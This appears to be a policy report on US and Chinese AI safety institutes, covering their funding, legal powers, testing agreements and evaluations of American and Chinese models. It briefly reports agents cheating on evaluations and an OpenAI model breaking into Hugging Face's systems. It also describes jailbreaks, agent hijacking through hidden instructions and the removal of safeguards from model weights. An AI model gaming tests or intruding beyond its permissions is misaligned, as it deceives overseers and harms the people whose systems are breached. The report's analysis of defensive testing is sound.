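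The $850 million reflects the size of the American government more than the center's needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. IFP also tried to estimate what the work itself would cost, which is a more sensible approach. It estimated how many people the center would need for each task it had been given in the AI Action Plan and by the commerce secretary, then added computing, contracts and support staff. It also spoke to organisations that already evaluate models and checked its figures against British staffing.

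The cheapest useful version of the center that IFP describes would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but would have to drop many secondary tasks. A center that could do everything on the list would need $84 million. The largest item is $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, followed by $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the tests.

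These estimates depend on the task list, which includes work with little bearing on frontier risk, such as promoting American standards abroad. A center that did only safety testing might need less than $84 million, but IFP wrote that research on hidden backdoors in models could use many more people than it had allowed for. Its range is at least a reasonable guide. By that measure, the center's current budget is too small even for the cheap version, which the administration's request for $27 million would just about cover.

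Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, gave a higher figure. At a hearing on 22 July 2026 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026), he said the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". He sponsors a bill that would write the center into law with $20 million a year. In June, he proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. His $100 million figure is therefore an informed guess, though it is not far from IFP's more detailed estimate.

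### CnAISDA's missing budget

The Chinese association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, Singer and colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed the association, but such backing can bring permission and prestige without money.

That finding describes the association's first year, and young organisations can change quickly. The association has been active since, but a member could have paid for the July 2026 workshop in Shanghai, for example, from its own funds. An association that mainly holds meetings can operate this way for a long time.

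The members have plenty of money and people, but their combined budgets and staff would be a very poor measure of the resources devoted to AI safety, because they also do a lot of other work. Tsinghua and Peking are full universities, with departments of history and medicine, and CAICT works on telecommunications as well as AI. Even the specialised AI laboratories spend much of their effort on making models more capable, so counting their full budgets as safety spending would include money spent on developing AI.

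Much of the members' safety work would exist without the association. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a budget of 1,000 million yuan and spends 30 million of it on testing models for dangerous abilities, up from 25 million before the association began. At most 5 million of that spending is due to the association, and less if the laboratory would have expanded its testing anyway. Counting the laboratory's whole budget would attribute all 1,000 million to the association. People are just as easy to overcount, because many of the association's leading figures also hold posts at Tsinghua.

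Anyone who counted all of Tsinghua's resources for China would also have to count all of NIST's for the United States, and perhaps those of the national laboratories that help the US center with tests. It is fairer to compare what each institute controls, and separately what each country spends on frontier safety overall. The US center is far ahead on the first measure, with about $10 million, while outsiders could find no funds for its Chinese counterpart in 2025.

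The second comparison is harder because no one has published a reliable total for either country. Singer and colleagues judged that the Chinese field was "far less mature" than the American one in technical work and policy. But members of the association such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT do evaluate models, so China has some paid testers even though the association itself had none. The association's lack of a budget is good evidence that the Chinese government had not set out to build a testing agency under that name, but much weaker evidence about how much the Chinese state spends on the problem.

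### Congress, the White House and the center's money

In the United States, Congress and the White House may also differ in their commitment. For fiscal 2026, Congress favored more funding than the White House did, at least for NIST. The White House asked to cut the agency's budget by $325 million from its 2025 level, but MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee proposed raising it by nearly $123 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee described the final law as a rejection of the president's "draconian, misguided funding cuts".

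Congress protected NIST, which houses the center, but did little for AI safety and showed no particular interest in the center itself. The local projects account for nearly all of NIST's budget increase that year, and funding for its laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million. The center got the same $10 million as before.

The White House was the first to propose an increase for fiscal 2027, with a request that would nearly triple the center's budget. At the July hearing, Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Members of both parties also supported more funding. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have voted for Obernolte's $100 million. In April, ARI (2026) organised a letter in which companies, universities and advocacy groups asked appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center.

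None of this had produced a larger appropriation by mid-November. A president's request is weak evidence of commitment because Congress has to provide the money, and a member who withdraws an amendment commits no money either. An appropriation at the higher level, repeated the next year, would be better evidence. A yearly budget is an instalment cost in Quek's sense, so even $27 million in 2027 would be a stronger sign if the following Congress provided it again.

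The administration could have given the center more resources without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a separate fund that could pay for one-off investments. Congress's $10 million ceiling might make it awkward to shift money within NIST, but other agencies could lend the center staff or pay it to evaluate models. If officials had thought the work urgent, they could have used some of these routes in 2026.

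The administration has also shown that it can fund AI when it wants to. On the day of the July hearing, Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reported a plan to use AI in federal science agencies' work. The pledge is 500 times the center's annual budget, but that ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because a research programme costs more than a testing office and the pledge may cover several years. Still, another $17 million for the center would be only about a third of 1% of the pledge.

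By 2026, being new no longer explained the center's small budget. That July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Obernolte cited the attack at the hearing as a reason to properly fund the center, whose appropriation was still the one it had received two years earlier.

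## What can each institute require AI developers to do?

Neither institute can require a developer to do anything. The US center tests models that companies choose to hand over, and no known law gives CnAISDA any authority over Chinese developers. The institutes may lack binding powers because neither government cares enough to grant them, or because testers learn more when companies have nothing to fear from them.

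### The US center's legal basis

Congress has never passed a law founding the US center. The Biden administration set it up just after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, links the institute to that order.

An executive order can tell federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but it can't create new ones. The institute therefore had only the powers of its host, NIST. Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, NIST studies how to measure AI systems and supports voluntary standards for them. It can publish a guideline on testing for biological risks, for example, but a company that ignores the guideline breaks no law.

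Biden's order contained one compulsory measure. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require companies training the most powerful models to report to the government, including on their own safety tests. That requirement lapsed when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute lost no powers, because it had never had the power to enforce the requirement.

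The center survived Trump's withdrawal of the order because the order was only an instruction, and NIST's general powers stayed in force. Congress also kept providing money, and the new administration gave the center work, including tests of Chinese models.

A future administration could easily undo this arrangement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and rewrote its tasks in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, and another secretary could probably close it the same way. Congress's spending instructions for 2026 would have done little to prevent that, because they set no minimum spending for the center. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to write the center into law, wants to make its work permanent. MeriTalk traced the idea to a bipartisan task force on AI that he helped lead in the previous Congress.

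### How a testing agreement works

The process starts when a company signs an agreement with the center, as Anthropic and OpenAI first did in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as a kind of agreement that is not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that by then the center had renegotiated the two original agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither NIST announcement names Meta, which also builds advanced models.

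These companies give the center access to new models before release, and the center can continue testing them afterward. Companies frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks one how to grow a pathogen may learn only that it refuses. A version without safeguards lets testers see what the model can do, and therefore what an attacker might get by tricking it or by stealing a copy and removing the safeguards.

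Evaluators from other parts of the government can join the center's testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because a realistic test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon might contain secrets. NIST gives the center the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

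The findings go to the company and to the government. In 2024 the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two developers, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The 2026 announcement lists "driving voluntary product improvements" and adds the purpose of informing the government about international competition in AI. Neither announcement includes a commitment to publish the results. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

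If the testers find that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, they can tell the company and warn other officials. Neither announcement describes a power to delay the release, and a non-binding agreement could not force the company to wait. The company decides whether to fix the model, postpone it or release it as planned. It could also decline to share its next model with the testers.

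By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 of these evaluations, some on leading models before their release. That is a lot of access for a small office with no legal power. But the total doesn't show how long the testers had with each model, how many models companies released without a test, or what changed as a result.

### Bills to put the center into law

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, and three other Republicans. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, according to the committee's Republicans, who described the changes in the replacement text as conforming and technical.

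The bill, as drafted, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, giving the center its fourth name. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the center would have to define which systems count as frontier. It would evaluate frontier models from the United States and foreign adversaries, support voluntary standards, and compare American capabilities with those of rivals. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

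The draft also lists security problems for the center to work on, mostly things people do to models, such as tampering with them or tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Foushee offered an amendment to add "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so the amendment would make loss of control more clearly part of the center's duties.

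None of this would let the center compel a company to do anything. The bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. It would also stop federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. For instance, if a developer told the center about a serious flaw in an unreleased model, a state regulator could not use that disclosure to restrict the model. It is less clear whether the same protection would cover the center's test results, because the center would produce them itself, but from a model the company supplied.

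The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and would need a company's consent to release information it had provided.

The bill would give the center more influence inside the government. The director would take part whenever the White House brought agencies together on AI policy, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would ease the center's difficulty in competing for staff. The bill would also allow, but not require, the secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST and what further authority it needs.

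The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly appropriations. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. The law would expire after five years, so it would protect the center from a hostile commerce secretary only temporarily.

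AIP's science legislation tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's vote as the latest action on the bill. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote is a modest sign of commitment, since members gave up very little by supporting a center that cannot regulate anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* reported that the same committee approved nine AI bills in 2024, but the center still has no founding law.

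Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also published a discussion draft of a much broader proposal in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Some people who want a stronger center might therefore still oppose the draft because it overrides state laws.

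In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks, then hire a licensed auditor to check whether the frameworks were adequate and the developers followed them. The center would certify the auditors and receive their reports.

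This would be a real change, because a developer that refused to cooperate with an auditor would break the law. But an auditor's report would not give the center the power to block a model's release.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports the bill, wanted a committee vote in September. After the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In November, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety and promised to push for bipartisan legislation. Seven of them were Republicans, despite what *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called the White House's "steadfast opposition to regulating AI".

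Another House bill, also from July, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors would have little reason to propose this if the federal government already clearly had this power.

### CnAISDA's legal status

It is unclear whether CnAISDA has its own legal form. A national association in China would normally register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and have a government body as its supervisor, but neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues mention a registration or identify a supervisor. The word "network" in its Chinese name doesn't imply any particular legal form. The English name was also unsettled at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who appears closely connected to the association, called it a "network" in a newspaper article about the launch.

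In Paris in February 2025, CnAISDA presented a document proposing that governments, scientists and companies cooperate internationally. The document has serious aims, including early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks and the ability to curb the spread and use of dangerous models, but it places no duties on Chinese developers.

No published Chinese rule is known to give CnAISDA a task either. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", which could have led to a formal role for a national institute. Singer and colleagues note that the decision did not specify which risks the system should address, and that it did not necessarily imply a plan for an institute. The official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and international relations.

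Some of CnAISDA's members have closer ties to the state. CAICT's parent ministry, for example, also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's safety commitments, a domestic version of the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit. Like the American testing agreements, these commitments are voluntary, but CnAISDA did not issue them.

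The best evidence of CnAISDA's official standing is that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission publicly said the government backed it, as AI Frontiers reported in 2025. Fu had also written that the association was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues thought the commission, which had recently taken a larger role in AI, might be the department behind the association.

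Government backing for CnAISDA could mean several things. Officials may simply have allowed a group of scientists to represent China abroad, which would give CnAISDA very little influence. The planning commission may supervise it. Or ministries may have to consult it before they write new rules, which could give it a great deal of influence. A statement from the commission does not oblige the regulators who write China's AI rules to take CnAISDA's advice.

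A lack of formal power may matter less in China than in the United States, because a Chinese developer might think it unwise to refuse a request from a body with the commission's support, even if the law allowed it. American companies also have reasons to keep their government happy, since it buys their products and could regulate them later. Informal pressure should therefore count in both countries, but only where there is some sign that officials use it. The US center has at least persuaded companies to hand over models, while Singer and colleagues saw few signs in 2025 that CnAISDA was trying to do so.

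### Does voluntary testing show weak commitment?

Governments treat many other dangerous products very differently from AI. The Associated Press compared AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests. The agency publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar comparison with aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot certify their own products. It argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the center has done 40 evaluations, but people who cannot read the results still have to rely on the companies.

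The US government has also had chances to ask for more. A June 2026 executive order requested early access to models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities and kept it voluntary. The White House did not disclose the framework's text or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The center's mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An administration with little wish to restrain developers would be likely to make these choices.

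A government could take the risk seriously and still start with voluntary testing. Regulators know much less about which test results should stop a model's release than about what makes a car unsafe, and a bad rule could be hard to remove. The British institute also began with voluntary access. The Federation of American Scientists adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, so even lawmakers who want compulsory testing may hesitate to put an agency in charge of it.

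Companies may also be more open with a body that can't punish them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, partly because NASA does not regulate them. An AI company might hesitate to give a regulator a version of its model without safeguards, because anything alarming the regulator found could delay the release. Obernolte's bill reflects this reasoning by barring governments from using companies' information to regulate them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which it might not have done for a body that could block its products.

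This is a plausible explanation of the center's good access, but there is little evidence for it. Legal power can also produce access. Drug companies give regulators large amounts of clinical trial data because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. AI companies may be cooperating partly because they expect compulsory rules if they don't. Five companies' willingness to sign is also weak evidence of what a less careful developer would do, or what the same five would do if a bad result threatened a very valuable product.

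Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a warning from the center would cost a company $100 million in lost trust and government business. If each week of delay costs it $20 million, the company would be willing to wait up to five weeks while it fixed the problem. If its next model is worth ten times as much, each week of delay costs $200 million, and the company would wait only half a week. The more capable model may also be more dangerous, so voluntary restraint could weaken as the need for it grows.

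A government could get the benefits of both approaches by having one body test models in confidence and giving another the power to delay their release. The first body would need some way to pass a serious warning to the other, and Obernolte's bill might make that harder. In the United States, no federal body clearly has the power to act on such a warning. The agreements are therefore fairly good evidence that the US government wants to know what frontier models can do, but poor evidence that it would stop a company from releasing one.

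A division of labour better explains CnAISDA's lack of power, because the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), already has binding powers over public-facing generative AI. The argument about openness explains little, since CnAISDA showed few signs of seeking models to test.

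## What risks is the US center told to test for, and what has it tested?

The US center's current mission is to test AI for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and to assess foreign adversaries' models. Its mission text does not mention loss of control. The center published evaluations of two American models in 2024 and has published no evaluations of American models since. It has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, all after the Trump administration recast it in 2025.

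### The mission in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce released a strategic vision for the US AISI based on two principles: that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance that science and "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation". The vision already showed some rivalry with China. The department wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", and few people in Washington would have counted China among them.

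In June 2025 Lutnick gave the recast center six tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). NIST's website still listed all six, almost word for word, in autumn 2026.

| Subject | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety; support safe and responsible innovation | Help industry with testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Same |
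| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Same |
| Risks | Tests covered biology, hacking, AI development and safeguards | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Same |
| Foreign models | No published evaluations | Assess adversaries' models, their spread, possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Same |
| Role abroad | Joint tests with Britain; work with the network of institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of standards | Same |
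| Loss of control | Covered by Biden's 2023 executive order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The center has worked on cyber, biological and chemical risks throughout. The US AISI's first published tests covered hacking and biology, and the TRAINS Taskforce, which it founded in November 2024, also took on chemical risks.

The word "safety" is gone from the center's six tasks, which are about security instead. Security usually means protection against somebody, such as a hacker or a foreign state. The term fits less well when an AI system acts against its users' wishes without having been attacked.

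Biden's 2023 executive order defined the models of greatest concern partly by whether they could evade human control or oversight through deception. The closest phrase in the later texts, "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' systems and concerns what a foreign developer might have planted in them.

The phrase "demonstrable risks", which the department did not define, could also exclude loss of control, depending on how the center reads it. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that testers knew how to measure a model's help with hacking but not its tendency to escape control. That became harder to say after July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the center could test for loss of control without new instructions, but NIST did not add it when it revised the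 text a few months later.

### Two American models, tested before release

The US AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out four weeks after the model. The institutes ran separate tests in four areas and compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

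In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to take actions. The testers' program sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed an action, and the program carried it out on a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached the limit on steps.

For biology, the US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about them. Testing the model alone would therefore have underestimated what a user with ordinary scientific software could do.

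The American hacking test had 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 of them (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the "apprentice" level, Claude succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best comparison model.

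A third set of tests measured how well the model could do AI research. In one of nine challenges, it had to train an image classifier to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. On a scale where the starting solution scored 0% and the best human one 100%, Claude averaged 57%. Its predecessor averaged 46%, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found no statistically significant difference. The standard errors were 7.3 and 5.3 points, so if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

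√(7.3² + 5.3²) ≈ 9 points

The 11-point gap is only about 1.2 times that, and chance could easily produce it with so few tasks.

The safeguard tests had the clearest result. The US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute could also routinely get past the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the biology and safeguard results revealed "significant shortcomings".

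In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, using many of the same tests but not testing safeguards. This time the American testers gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This scoring is generous, because a model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But it suits the risk, since a hacker can also keep trying. On this measure o1 solved 18 challenges (45%), and the best comparison model solved 35%. Their average success rates on a single attempt were 35% and 30%.

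Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Few private testers could have had access to these experts.

o1 was weaker than human experts on most of the biology questions, but it matched them on complex DNA cloning problems when the testers took the most common of its 20 answers. The US AISI also rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and most scores fell. Some of the new errors were very small, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. o1 scored 48% on AI research, about the same as the best comparison model.

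Both tests probably underestimated the models' abilities. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, so some of its failures may have come from faults that OpenAI later fixed. The British hacking tasks were mostly at or below apprentice level, and none required the skill of state hackers.

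The institutes cautioned against reading their results as showing whether a model was safe to release. The US AISI was still uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risk. Neither test directly measured whether a model would act against its developers' wishes. The AI research tests came closest, since a model that can improve other models could speed up AI progress beyond what safety researchers can follow.

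### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and it published the first on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks.

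The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. The center also tested for agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

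Some of the other measurements had little to do with frontier risk. The center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. It tracked downloads of DeepSeek models, which had risen nearly 1,000% since January. It also found that one American model, identified as GPT-5 mini in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), cost 35% less to use for similar performance.

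Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center was more careful, and MeriTalk quoted its disclaimer that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on Eric Hartford's website, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. The objection to Lutnick's rhetoric is fair, but it does not refute the main security results, because a model that attackers can easily hijack is a risk to its users even if its developer meant no harm.

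The testing conditions may also have affected the comparison. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that the center ran the models from their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can run its models this way. But a company's online service can have extra filters, so the results may not apply to people who use DeepSeek's own app.

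CAISI's second evaluation of Chinese AI, in December 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 40% of the challenges in Cybench, the hacking benchmark the US AISI had used on o1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi had the highest score, 93.1%, on a set of advanced school mathematics problems.

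The center again measured political content. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Kimi had also attracted few users, with a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. The published results included no tests of safeguards or hijacking.

### Measuring the gap in 2026

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

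The center's estimate uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and picks the scores that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On the center's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. DeepSeek V4 would have an even chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 800, while GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

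The size of the gap depends on the tasks the center chose. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on one mathematics benchmark, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Developers cannot have trained their models on the answers to a private test, and the center committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

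Other choices are easier to dispute. The center gave five subject areas equal weight, but its results table lists one benchmark for abstract reasoning and three for mathematics. The reasoning test, on which DeepSeek did badly, therefore counted for much more than any one of the mathematics tests, on which it did well. The center also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Eight months is a reasonable estimate, but another equally defensible set of tests could move it by some months in either direction.

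The evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal of the 2025 finding and a result Lutnick would not have wanted. The evaluation included no results on safeguards, hijacking or biological weapons, so its only evidence on frontier risk was about the model's hacking ability and general skill.

The next assessment, of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, covered much more. CAISI released it on 17 July, a month after the model came out. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) called the model probably the most capable with public weights at that time. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

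| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21% | Not tested | 41% | 38% | 57% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39% | 32% | 71% | 48% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42% | 44% | 78% | 61% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 90% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
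| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, a large improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025.

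An attacker who has a model's weights could bypass all of these safeguards by altering the weights to stop it from refusing requests. The center therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

In the safeguard tests, the American models had the filters that their developers put on public versions, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards built into their weights. That is realistic for people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, but the center did not test Z.ai's online service. The biology test measured whether answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would look more dangerous than it was.

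The center turned off the American models' outer filters for the ability tests. The public learned from a report about a Chinese model that the model with the greatest ability to build attacks was American. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

Two more Chinese models followed. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The news list on the center's NIST-run site also has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

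### AI agents and chemistry

The center has also done work that is not about a single model. In January 2025 it published experiments on agent hijacking. It later built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic AI-written files, and developed a program that searches for new attacks by repeatedly modifying the most effective ones, according to slides from NIST (2026). Searching for new attacks is useful because a model that resists every known attack can still be vulnerable to others.

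The center joined the British institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers in analysing a public competition to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was less common.

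The center also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. This bears more directly on loss of control than hijacking does, because nobody has told the agent to cheat. An agent that passes a test without doing the task is acting against its testers' intentions, though people can still easily stop it.

The center worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, and they were no more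 likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Government officials chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject. Scale presented it as a way to learn how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy on questions is only indirect evidence of that. A novice might be unable to use a correct answer, or might get the same information from a textbook. Scale sells testing services and hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success.

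### Published and unpublished tests

| Published | Model | Country | What the center reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | Biology, hacking, AI research, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Biology, hacking, AI research |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content, downloads |
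| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Ability, political content, downloads |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Ability, cost |
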